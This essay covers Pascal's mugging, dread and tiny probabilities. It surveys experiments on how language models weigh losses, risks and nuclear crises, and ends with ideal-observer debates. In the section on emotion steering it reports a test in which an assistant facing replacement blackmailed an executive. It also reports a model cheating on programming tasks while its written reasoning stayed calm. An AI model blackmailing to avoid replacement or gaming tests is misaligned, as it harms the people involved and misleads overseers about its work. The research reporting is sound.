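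Bradley Monton's defence starts from the fact that people live only once. Following expected value is a good policy for someone who can repeat a gamble until the results average out, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a mugger's bet quadrillions of times. Wilkinson accepts this as a good argument about a person's own life but thinks it is weaker in ethics, where many people make separate decisions and some of the gambles will pay off. That reply works only with a very large number of people. Everyone alive today would have to take Pascal's bet more than a million times each before they could expect a single success.

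It is also hard to say what a threshold applies to. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below about 1 in 10,000. An official who used a slightly higher threshold would ignore the chance of an accident at the rare-disaster plant in any single year, but not the chance over the plant's forty years, which is about 1 in 250. The official's decision would therefore depend on whether the licence came up for renewal every year.

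The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that people who round small probabilities down to zero can be exploited through a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. She also doubts that rounding down changes as much as its supporters expect. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a forum post about her working paper, rounding down protects people from Pascal's mugger, but she argues that it does not defeat the case for giving priority to the far future, since the chance of affecting the future need not be tiny.

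A third approach gives claims about huge stakes very low odds from the start. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with a "leverage penalty". Very few people can decide the fate of a billion others, so anyone who seems able to should start by putting the odds that they really can at about one in a billion. The expected number of lives at stake then stays small, however large a number the mugger names.

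Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could rule out claims that are probable enough to take seriously. People are sometimes in a position to affect billions of lives, as Stanislav Petrov was in 1983, and ordinary evidence about his job would have been enough to overcome odds of one in a billion. But no evidence could overcome the penalty for a number as large as the mugger's. Even if he stopped the sun in the sky to prove his powers, the witness would still be far more likely to be dreaming.

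In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. This is sensible because a calculation that favors giving one's wallet to a stranger in an alley probably contains an error. Like the leverage penalty, the advice explains why people should distrust particular offers, but it does not help when the probability really is known, as it is in the devil's trades.

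### Why people refuse to pay

Few people who refuse the mugger have a theory about limits or thresholds. Yudkowsky asked why he himself would refuse. He wondered whether he had an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments that anyone could make, whether he disliked any choice that would most likely end in a loss, or whether he ignored tiny probabilities. He asked because he worried that an artificial intelligence without these instincts might let the mugger's threat override all its other goals.

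The dislike of being exploited has a practical basis. A person who paid once would soon meet more muggers, so a policy of refusing is worth having even if one of them might be telling the truth. But this can't explain every refusal. In what Wilkinson calls Dyson's Wager, a donor can either give $2,000 to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, or fund speculative physics that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Nobody is trying to cheat the donor, yet Wilkinson admits his own intuition is against funding the physics when the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. An aversion to losses could be part of the explanation, because a donor who funded the physics would almost certainly sacrifice a life for nothing.

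Disbelief is a simpler explanation. Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's post said that nobody has such powers or that the mugger is lying. Someone who thinks this has given the claim lower odds than the story allows, perhaps without putting a number on them, but has not rejected expected value. If disbelief is what matters, people should be more willing to bet on tiny chances when they trust the source. Lotteries fit this prediction, because millions of people buy tickets with odds of one in tens of millions, even though they know the operator makes a profit. But tickets are also cheap and fun, so this is only weak evidence.

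People may also refuse because they treat any small probability as zero. Wilkinson cites several experiments in which people neglected much larger probabilities than the mugger's:

- Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.
- Many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.
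- In an insurance experiment, some participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

None of these experiments offered people an astronomical prize, so they are indirect evidence about Pascal's mugging. People also buy lottery tickets, which suggests that they don't always ignore tiny chances.

Insensitivity to large numbers could have the same effect. If people felt the value of happy days as they judge the death tolls of wars, with an exponent of 0.32, the mugger's 1,000 quadrillion days would seem only about 575,000 times as good as one. Multiplied by a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, that value is almost nothing. But this curve has no upper limit, so the mugger would only have to offer more days, in this case about 10⁵⁰. A person would resist every offer only if their feelings had a ceiling, as Anders suspected. That ceiling would make them timid, and they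 might see little difference between a catastrophe that humanity survives and one that it does not.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing one feature of the bet at a time. If people refuse because they dislike being exploited, more of them should accept when nobody profits. If they disbelieve the mugger, more should accept when a machine they have inspected draws the winning number. If they ignore small probabilities, they should refuse just as often when the chance is one in a million as when it is one in 10 quadrillion.

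In the alley, people probably refuse mainly out of disbelief, because they can dismiss the mugger before they think about any numbers. Disbelief can't explain refusing the devil's last ticket, since the story guarantees the odds. A dislike of near-certain loss and a weak sense of scale are more plausible explanations there. None of these explanations involves dread of a catastrophe, and a person who refuses Yudkowsky's mugger is probably not frightened for the people he threatens to kill.

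### When dread favours the tiny probability

Dread often has the opposite effect. Because of probability neglect, people may stay almost as afraid when a danger becomes far less likely, so even a minute risk can dominate a decision. The insurance experiment that Wilkinson cites also found this pattern. Its title describes the response to unlikely events as "bimodal" because, when the chance of a loss was 1%, some people offered nothing for insurance while others offered much more than the expected loss.

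A frightened person and a fanatic may make the same choice for different reasons. The fanatic acts on a tiny probability because the outcome is so large, and would ignore the same probability if less were at stake. The frightened person responds to how vivid the outcome is, and may react the same way whether an accident would kill 50,000 people or five million. Dread can therefore lead people to sacrifice a great deal to avoid an unlikely harm, even when accepting the risk has the higher expected value.

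A clever mugger would describe what might happen to the victim's own daughter rather than mention quadrillions of strangers. Similarly, a preacher's detailed description of hell adds no evidence that hell exists, but it may make Pascal's wager much more persuasive.

People are most likely to let a tiny probability rule their decisions when they can picture the harm, when it would hurt someone they love, and when they trust whoever warns them. A precaution that is cheap or paid for by someone else makes this more likely. People are more likely to refuse to act when the harm is only a number, the claim sounds absurd, and the person making it wants their money now. These conditions have little to do with how likely the harm is, so someone who relies on feeling could ignore a real but unfamiliar danger and spend heavily on a familiar one that is almost impossible.

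### Is the intuition against fanaticism evidence?

Many philosophers reject fanaticism because it seems absurd. Wilkinson thinks this intuition deserves little weight, because people handle small probabilities so badly. Beckstead and Thomas also suggest that we might be able to explain the intuition away. Nobody can grasp payoffs as large as those in the examples, and people may go on suspecting a trick or a mistake even when an example rules these out.

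An emotional origin does not by itself discredit the intuition, but the feeling has to respond to something relevant to fanaticism. Someone who recoils because the mugger is probably lying is reacting sensibly, but to the mugger rather than the principle. If they recoil because they have treated a small probability as zero, they have judged a different bet. An aversion to giving up something certain for almost certainly nothing is more relevant, because fanaticism implies that we should make that trade. This aversion may be a reasonable attitude to risk, or it may be the habit that made healthy people turn down good bets on coin tosses.

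Innumeracy can't be the whole explanation, since Wilkinson understands the mathematics and still feels drawn to the intuition. But even experts can't picture 10^50,000 years, so a failure of imagination may be part of the explanation.

That difficulty also affects one of the arguments for fanaticism. The devil's trades are persuasive because each new ticket seems better than the last. This is easy to judge when the choice is between one year and ten, but near the end it is between 10⁴⁹⁹⁹⁹ years and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, with almost no chance of getting either. If people can't trust their reaction to the final ticket because the numbers are too large, they can't fully trust their approval of the late swaps. The Indology objection is less affected because it relies on consistency rather than on a sense of how good a vast prize would be.

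The intuition is therefore some evidence against fanaticism, but it does not settle the matter, because every alternative is also counterintuitive. It is a better guide to real offers of such bets, which nearly always come from someone who is lying or mistaken. Someone who felt no fear of being cheated could reach the same conclusion from experience of how often such promises come true.

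## How do language models weigh losses and catastrophes?

Yudkowsky worried that an artificial intelligence without human instincts might give in to Pascal's mugger. Researchers can now present language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with bets and crises and record what they choose. This is an imperfect test of how someone who feels no dread would decide. Nobody has shown that the models feel fear, but they learned from human writing, much of it by or about frightened people.

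In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explain why a language model might represent emotions. A model first learns to predict the next words of a text, and it probably does this better if it represents emotions, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Developers then train the model to answer as a helpful assistant, and it can draw on the same knowledge of people in that role.

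A language model may refuse a bet because it is repeating what frightened people write, or accept one because it is repeating a textbook on expected value. A model may also follow cautious rules that people first learned through fear, much as patients who suffered brain damage as adults still knew the moral rules they had learned earlier. Researchers can record this behaviour in experiments without settling whether models feel anything.

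### Winning and losing small sums

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. Nine were chat models, and one was a base model, trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The models answered on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In a separate task, they chose between sure amounts and 50:50 gambles. Each chat model completed the tasks 30 times, as if it were 30 participants.

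When each sum appeared in its own prompt, its size made little difference to the rating. Psychologists describe the effect of size with an exponent, as they do for judgements of war deaths. The standard exponent for people's choices about money is 0.88, but the chat models' ratings gave exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. A loss of £12 is 60 times as large as a loss of 20p, but with an exponent of 0.2 it seems only 2.3 times as bad, compared with about 37 times with an exponent of 0.88.

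Eight of the nine chat models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Google's Gemini 3 Flash put large wins at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, rated gains more intensely only for amounts above about £2. People who did a similar task rated gains and losses roughly equally. The base model also rated gains more intensely, so training assistants to be agreeable probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may learn it from language, since people use positive emotion words more often than negative ones.

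They tested the effect of comparison in two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. When these models rated all the sums in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so the ratings were nearly proportional to the money. The tilt towards gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and became a slight tilt towards losses in Kimi K2.5. The ratings also became more proportional when the models rated one sum at a time with their earlier ratings in view. This suggests that comparison itself made a difference, although answering with a single list might also have encouraged the models to spread their ratings out. Fetherstonhaugh's students likewise made fewer mistakes about lives saved when they saw the treatments side by side.

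The models' choices showed little loss aversion. A loss-aversion estimate of 1 means that a loss counts as much as an equal gain. The chat models' estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 in the classic estimate for people and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. GPT-4o mini gambled more than half the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value, and Llama 4 Maverick seldom gambled. When the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value, most models usually took the sure amount, so they were somewhat cautious about risk even though they gave losses little extra weight.

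Asking a model how a loss would feel is a poor way to predict what it will do about one, because the models' ratings did not reliably explain these choices any better than the amounts of money did. Kimi K2.5 seemed to be an exception when it could see its earlier ratings, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between its 30 simulated participants. A second study, about rises and falls in share prices, produced similar results.

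The choices look much like those of the two patients whose amygdala damage removed their loss aversion but left them responsive to the odds. But a £12 loss is too small to ruin anyone, so the result can't show whether a model would weigh losses and gains as evenly if a town were at stake.

### Why the studies disagree

Other experiments have found models that are more cautious or more loss-averse than people, or that share people's biases. The results differ partly because of how the choices are worded. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested prospect theory, which predicts that people gamble more when facing losses than when facing gains, by giving five models choices between safe, moderate and risky options with equal expected value.

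In one scenario, a coach picks tactics for the last two minutes of a championship game. The models chose the riskiest tactics in 1% of cases when the game was tied and in 86% when the team was 15 points behind. In two of the three English-language military and trade scenarios, models were also more likely to match an opponent's move, rather than negotiate, when the text emphasised losses. But in a scenario about changing careers, the models chose the safe option more often when they faced a loss. When Payne gave two of the models the same kind of choice in purely mathematical form, the framing effect disappeared.

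This suggests that models respond more to the stories people tell about each kind of situation than to losses as such. The sporting result also needs careful interpretation, because the two versions differ in more than wording. A coach who is 15 points behind has little reason to protect the score, so a desperate attack may be good tactics.

Another reason is that some losses carry information. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests, with 120 people taking each. One was a reworded version of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn from experience which decks lose money. All five models did better than the people. Four also reacted more strongly to penalties than people did. This looks like the opposite of what Marks and Vollberg found,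 but the models in their study already knew the odds, while players in the Iowa task have to learn from their penalties.

The Iowa result bears on Damasio's claim that people need bodily feelings of good and bad to avoid the losing decks. Either the models have something that serves the same function as those feelings, or a player can learn to avoid the losing decks without it. The models may also have recognised the task from their training data, although Li and colleagues changed the wording and payoffs to make this less likely.

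In another of their tests, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, and players bet on whether that box was red or blue. People bet more as the odds improved from 6 to 4 up to 9 to 1, while the models changed their bets less. Two of the models staked about 90% whatever the odds, and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked less than 30%. The researchers' analysis suggests that all five models treated unlikely outcomes as less likely than they were, and did so more than people did. If the same were true at 1 in 10,000, models would give too little weight to rare disasters, but no outcome in this test was less likely than 1 in 10.

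How a language model weighs losses also depends on whose preferences it is expressing. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) told two OpenAI models to play survey respondents from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. The models received each person's age, sex, education and income, then chose between lotteries the real person had already faced. One choice was between 8 for certain and an even chance of 20 or 0.5. Both models were more risk-averse than the real respondents, and for Hong Kong and Nanjing their answers were less accurate in Chinese than in English. This shows that the models exaggerated other people's caution, which is separate from how cautious they would be when choosing for themselves.

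Differences between models can't explain all of these results, because GPT-4o's behavior varied across three of the studies. It was more risk-averse than people in the box game and when it role-played survey respondents, but it almost always chose the riskiest tactics when its team was behind.

Some consistency does appear when researchers separate a model's rating of a risk from its response to it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people steer a simulated drone, assign priorities to hospital patients and invest money. Participants first rated the risk, then decided. The models acted more cautiously as the rated risk rose, and at any given level of rated risk some models were bolder than others. Five models kept the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks, but the sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest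 with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models also differed from each other less than people did.

This is useful evidence that a model can have an attitude to risk separate from its estimate of the risk. The evidence that this attitude is stable across tasks is weaker, because the models' order matches perfectly across the three tasks only if Grok 4 is left out. With all six models, the order in the drone task was only weakly related to the order in the other two.

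### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne also ran the best-known experiment on models and catastrophe. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action had been replaced knew it was accidental.

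At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), no model used any of the eight options for backing down, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence. A blog post by Payne, quoted in Belshaw's *It's so over*, reports "little sense of horror or revulsion" at the prospect of all-out nuclear war. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes GPT-5.2 as a partial exception because it tended to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid cities.

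Payne did not vary anything like dread, and no people played the same games, so his experiment can't show that the models escalated because they felt no dread. He does cite an earlier study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. His own results also changed greatly depending on whether a game had a time limit. GPT-5.2 lost every game without one. In games with a time limit, it won 75% and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. A lack of dread can't explain that difference by itself, since it would presumably be the same in both kinds of game.

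Strategic nuclear war was rarer than the headlines suggested. Three games ended in it, but two of those endings came from the accident rule, according to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Those two games then stopped, so neither side could say that it had been a mistake. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026) reports that a researcher at RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether the simulation's design encouraged escalation. The worry is reasonable because every game produced a winner and the defeated side had no population to lose.

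Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear escalation through wargames, offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than it covers ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model that learned from these texts would sound more willing to fight than the people who wrote them. If Panda and Reddie are right, the models may have lacked examples of restraint rather than lacked fear. Developers could test this by training a model on more writing about how crises end peacefully.

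### Pascal's bets and ratings of hazards

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tests 28 models on the St Petersburg gamble, which has infinite expected value, and warns that a low bid is hard to interpret. A model might bid little because it has a reason to discount tiny chances of vast prizes, or only because it has learned to imitate the low bids of sensible people.

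Capping the prize could help distinguish these explanations. If the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, a cap of 1,024 makes the gamble worth 11 on average, and a cap of about a million makes it worth 21. A model that accounts for how much the bank can pay should bid more under the higher cap, while one that repeats a typical human answer might bid the same under both. But the player risks only an entry fee, so the test wouldn't show how a model responds to a tiny chance of a catastrophe.

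Ratings of real hazards would be more relevant. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of planning and decision-making methods, reports that most people overestimate the frequency of rare, vivid events such as murders and underestimate that of common ones such as heart attacks. Models trained on news may share this error, because each murder gets far more coverage than each heart attack. Researchers could ask models how many deaths each hazard on a list causes per year and, separately, how risky it is, then compare the answers with those of laypeople and experts. The list should include unfamiliar hazards, because a model's training data may contain the earlier psychological studies. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find.

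### Changing the representation of an emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then measured the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. To isolate the pattern characteristic of each emotion, they averaged the activity for that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

These patterns responded to danger as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken some Tylenol (paracetamol), and only the dose changed between messages. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. In another test, the user said they felt great, but the "terrified" pattern was stronger at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000.

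The researchers could also strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked, a technique they call steering. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him 22% of the time, though the released version rarely does. Blackmail became more common when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and less common when they strengthened "calm". Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant.

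Fear-like representations can therefore restrain a model or drive it to do harm, depending on which representation changes. In this test the assistant itself was in danger, so the result is weak evidence about the fear for other people that Jonas wanted. The result also concerns a decision to do harm, not a judgement about an unlikely disaster.

In another test, the model faced programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Strengthening its representation of "desperate" made it cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. So although models in the nuclear games discussed strikes in unemotional language, a representation of fear or desperation could still have influenced their choices.

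Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and makes no claim that Claude feels them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even this label goes too far, because an animal's emotions reorganise its attention, motivation and speed of decision, whereas Claude's representations change its output without doing so. This dispute doesn't affect the steering results, which concern what the model did.

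*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that steering a model towards fear when it assesses hazards in images shifts its decision criterion, which is how much evidence of danger it requires before calling something a hazard. Lowering the criterion makes the model miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and doesn't make it better at telling danger from safety. If fear only shifts the criterion, a rule that sets the criterion could replace it.

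Steering a model toward fear can change its choices without proving that fear in particular caused the change. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes two models whose bets changed when researchers added a pattern derived from the models' earlier betting, without reference to emotion. An experiment on fear therefore needs a comparison in which researchers strengthen an unrelated pattern by the same amount.

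### A test still missing

None of these experiments holds the expected loss constant while making the disaster rarer and larger. A simple test of this kind would describe a yearly risk and ask how many certain deaths a year the participant would accept to remove it. Every risk in the table below has an expected toll of five deaths a year, but different rules for weighing risks give very different answers.

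| Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Answer by expected value | Answer by Buchak's formula, r(p) = p² | Answer by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 5 | Almost 10 | Up to 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 | Almost 10 | Up to 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 5 million | 5 | Almost 10 | Up to 5 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 5 billion | 5 | Almost 10 | Up to 5 billion |

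Someone who neglects probability would also give larger answers as the disaster grows, though perhaps not as large as maximin allows. Someone whose sense of loss follows the curve for war deaths would not accept even one certain death to remove any of the uncertain risks.

People and models should answer the same questions. Some participants should see one risk at a time and others all five together, because comparison changed the models' ratings so much in Marks and Vollberg's study. Payne's results are a reason to repeat the questions with a power plant, an epidemic and bare numbers. Models should give their own answers and separately predict people's answers, because Song and colleagues found that such predictions can be wrong.

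Researchers could then repeat the test after strengthening or weakening a model's "afraid" pattern. They should leave the probability out of some descriptions and ask the model to estimate it from the evidence. If strengthening the pattern made the model accept a larger number of certain deaths to avoid the largest disasters, but did not change its estimates, fear would be affecting only the weight of the harm, as a risk function does. If the estimates rose too, the model would be making the same mistake as Carroll's students, who thought an election result more likely after imagining it.

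## Could a judge understand a catastrophe without being able to dread it?

A language model might give sensible answers about rare disasters without any understanding of what they would be like for the people in them. So might a person who never felt fear. Whether this would make either a worse judge depends on what people learn from feeling. Philosophers debated that question long before language models existed, when they asked what an ideal moral judge would be like.

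### Firth's observer and Smith's spectator

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth argued that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with approval. His observer knows every non-moral fact, is consistent and has no personal stake in the outcome. It can picture the consequences of every possible act as vividly as if it were seeing them, yet it is dispassionate. Considering the rare-disaster plant, it would picture the burning reactor and every evacuated street without feeling the fear that Jonas thought should accompany imagined loss.

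Firth considered giving the ideal observer love and compassion but decided against it. According to *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018), he thought these virtues help a judge only because they are closely related to knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. One could say the same of fear. If fear is useful because frightened people look harder at a danger, an observer who already sees everything does not need it.

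Richard Henson objected in 1956 that nothing in Firth's description of the ideal observer implies that the observer would prefer people to be happy. Campbell adds that a vivid imagination would make a vindictive person better at hurting people. Picturing 50,000 deaths therefore doesn't determine how the observer judges them unless the observer cares about those who die. Campbell's own version of the observer cares impartially about the welfare of every conscious creature.

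This change makes it harder to leave emotion out. Campbell cites Stephen Darwall's point that someone who cares about a person is prone to sadness when that person suffers. Presumably they would also be prone to fear when the person is in danger. Campbell mentions a simpler alternative in which the observer only desires people's welfare. A judge without dread would probably have to be like this observer.

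Critics also say that Firth's observer is too remote from human beings to guide them. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, doubts that people could know its reactions or would have any reason to act on them. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the ideal judge must be passionate, partly because passion provides a motive to act. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, answers the worry about knowledge by arguing that people can predict what the observer would approve of without sharing its point of view, just as they can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate.

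In Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the impartial spectator judges a person's emotion by imagining being in that person's situation, and approves of the emotion if it matches what the spectator then feels. Smith gives the example of a mother who hears her sick baby moaning. The baby feels only the present pain, but she is terrified of what the illness may lead to. Sympathy can therefore include dread on behalf of someone who doesn't know they are in danger. Jonas wanted people to feel this kind of dread for later generations.

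But Smith did not trust sympathy with the largest disasters. He imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man is sorry but sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. He still would not sacrifice all those people to save the finger. Smith says "reason, principle, conscience" stop him, because his benevolence is too feeble to do it. Here the spectator corrects a feeling that is far too weak.

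Another objection is that people build their spectator from the reactions of those around them, so a slaveholder's spectator may consider only other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe replies that people can go on to imagine a spectator who belongs to no particular society and takes everyone affected into account. This is a reasonable extension of Smith's theory, but a judge without sympathy could also follow the principle of taking everyone into account.

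### What a judge without dread might miss

Boyle (2023) introduces two kinds of imagining with an example from the philosopher Zeno Vendler. Two friends on a cliff watch people swim in a cold, rough sea, and one tells the other to imagine swimming in it. The other could picture a small figure among the waves, or imagine the cold and the taste of salt. Someone who had never been cold or wet could easily do the first but would struggle with the second. A judge might similarly picture an evacuation in every detail without knowing what it is like to leave home for good.

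The philosopher Frank Jackson described a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Most people think she learns something when she first sees red. If the same is true of grief, a judge who has never grieved cannot learn what it is like from any number of reports.

It is less clear that this would change the judge's decisions. Campbell's friend loathes beetroot and has never imagined enjoying it, but he buys Campbell beetroot chips because he knows Campbell likes them. Knowing how good or bad something is for someone may be enough to act well for them. But the friend can compare Campbell's pleasures with his own, which a judge who had never enjoyed or lost anything could not do. Human judges have a milder form of this problem with catastrophes. Nobody has felt the grief of everyone bereaved by 50,000 deaths, so everyone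 has to extrapolate from smaller losses.

Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent*, argue that a machine has nothing to extrapolate from. They think human values come from the needs of vulnerable bodies, and that emotions are responses to those values, as grief is to the value of close relationships. They quote the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who says that a being that cannot die cannot have courage and would find it mysterious that anyone would die for a friend. They accept that an AI system might pursue subgoals, such as acquiring money, that work somewhat like needs, but deny that these would give it human or moral values.

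This is a plausible account of where human values come from, but it doesn't show that only a being with human needs can know what those values are. A historian can understand what honour meant to duellists without wanting to duel. The more serious worry is that a judge with only second-hand knowledge would find it hard to notice when that knowledge was wrong, because it would have no experience of its own to check it against.

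Second-hand knowledge is also limited to what people have expressed. Residents may be uneasy about a plant for months before anyone can say why, and a judge who read only transcripts of meetings would miss their unease. It could still notice that families were moving away, but only if it had a reason to look.

It is also hard to know which facts to look for. Firth made his observer omniscient because he thought nobody could define which facts are relevant without referring to the observer. Richard Brandt suggested that a fact is relevant if learning it would change the observer's reaction. But facts often matter only in combination. Learning that a plant's emergency generators are in the basement means little to someone who doesn't know that the site can flood. Campbell's solution is to test the facts in every combination and order, but this is impractical because even 20 facts can be combined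 in more than a million ways. Fear may provide a shortcut, because a resident who is afraid of the sea will probably ask about flooding first.

Brandt's test also assumes that the observer reacts to something. A judge indifferent to everything would find no fact relevant, so the judge must have at least an aim, such as keeping people alive. This aim need not involve fear, but it determines what the judge notices.

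### Roeser on which decisions should stay with people

In the abstract of *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Roeser (2021) writes that human emotions "presumably by definition" outperform AI in ethical sensitivity and imagination, because these capacities depend on having a body and a place in the world. But a definition can't show that a machine would make worse decisions. Danielsen and Roeser, who offer more of an argument, think people could delegate some reasoning about economic values to machines, but that AI should at most support, and never replace, the people who make decisions that affect human values.

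Danielsen and Roeser's main example is the Dutch benefits scandal, which began around 2005. An automated system used by the tax authorities singled out families with dual citizenship and non-Western backgrounds. A tiny mistake could lead to a demand for enormous repayments. Many families were ruined, many children were taken from their parents, and the government fell in 2021. Danielsen and Roeser think a compassionate perspective could have alerted officials to the injustice.

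Perhaps it could, but people capable of compassion designed the system on racist assumptions, and others ignored the victims for years. A judge without feelings might have caught the problem earlier if it had been told to flag every penalty far out of proportion to the mistake. Danielsen and Roeser can reply that someone with the right values has to write that instruction. That is a good reason for people to set the standards, but it doesn't mean they must make every decision.

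Their rule also leaves unclear which decisions a machine could make. They point out that cost-benefit analysis contains hidden moral choices, and that changing the value assigned to a year of healthy life can reverse its conclusion. If so, hardly any decision about a dangerous technology is purely economic, so nearly all of them would have to stay with people.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow gives a different reason for keeping such decisions with people. He argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it, so a machine can offer only a "shallow simulacrum of ethics". A bereaved family might accept from someone who had also lost a child that a risk had been worth taking, but reject the same words from a machine. This is reason to doubt the machine's authority, but its advice could still be correct.

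### Learning from other people's losses

Most people who know anything about nuclear accidents learned it from others. The Belarusian writer Svetlana Alexievich interviewed survivors of Chernobyl for a book published in 1997. One father told her he had gone back to his abandoned town to take the door of his flat. His family had laid its dead on that door and marked the children's heights on it. An assessor would have valued the door at the price of a new one. A judge who read his account could learn that losing a home means losing things that money does not replace, even if the judge had never had a home.

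The dead can't testify about a disaster, and good storytellers get more attention than people who can't describe what happened. Most testimony also comes after the disaster. Beforehand, a judge could use people's fears as evidence, but it would need to know how often such fears are justified.

Suppose one plant in a hundred has a hidden fault, and residents become alarmed at 60% of the faulty plants and 30% of the sound ones. When residents are alarmed, the chance that their plant is faulty is then about 2% rather than 1%. That is too low to justify closing the plant but may be high enough to justify an inspection. If alarm were equally common at both kinds of plant, it would provide no evidence of a fault. The judge would also have to avoid counting a thousand residents who had read the same article as a thousand separate warnings.

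A judge without dread could also correct some familiar errors. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) note that plague outbreaks in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they caused more illness and death. They propose software modelled on Firth's observer to help people avoid such inconsistencies. Users would enter their values, and the software would gather the facts and identify the option that best fits those values.

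Giubilini and Savulescu think this advisor could take over two functions of emotion, by calculating where people rely on gut feeling and by pointing out morally relevant facts. They concede that it could not replace the feelings by which people endorse a judgement and are moved to act on it. It could also miss morally relevant facts, such as a harm its user had never thought of, because it would look for what matters by the user's standards. People, by contrast, sometimes discover through fear a value they did not know they had.

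The psychologist Paul Bloom supports part of this reply in *Against Empathy* (2016), where he argues that sharing other people's feelings makes us favour whoever we are thinking about. He discusses an experiment by Daniel Batson in which people could move a seriously ill girl named Sheri up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim to treatment. About three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings did so, compared with about a third of those who had tried to stay objective. Bloom recommends compassion instead, a concern for others that doesn't require sharing their pain. His argument therefore supports a judge who cares what happens to the victims but doesn't feel their terror.

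### A technology that nobody fears

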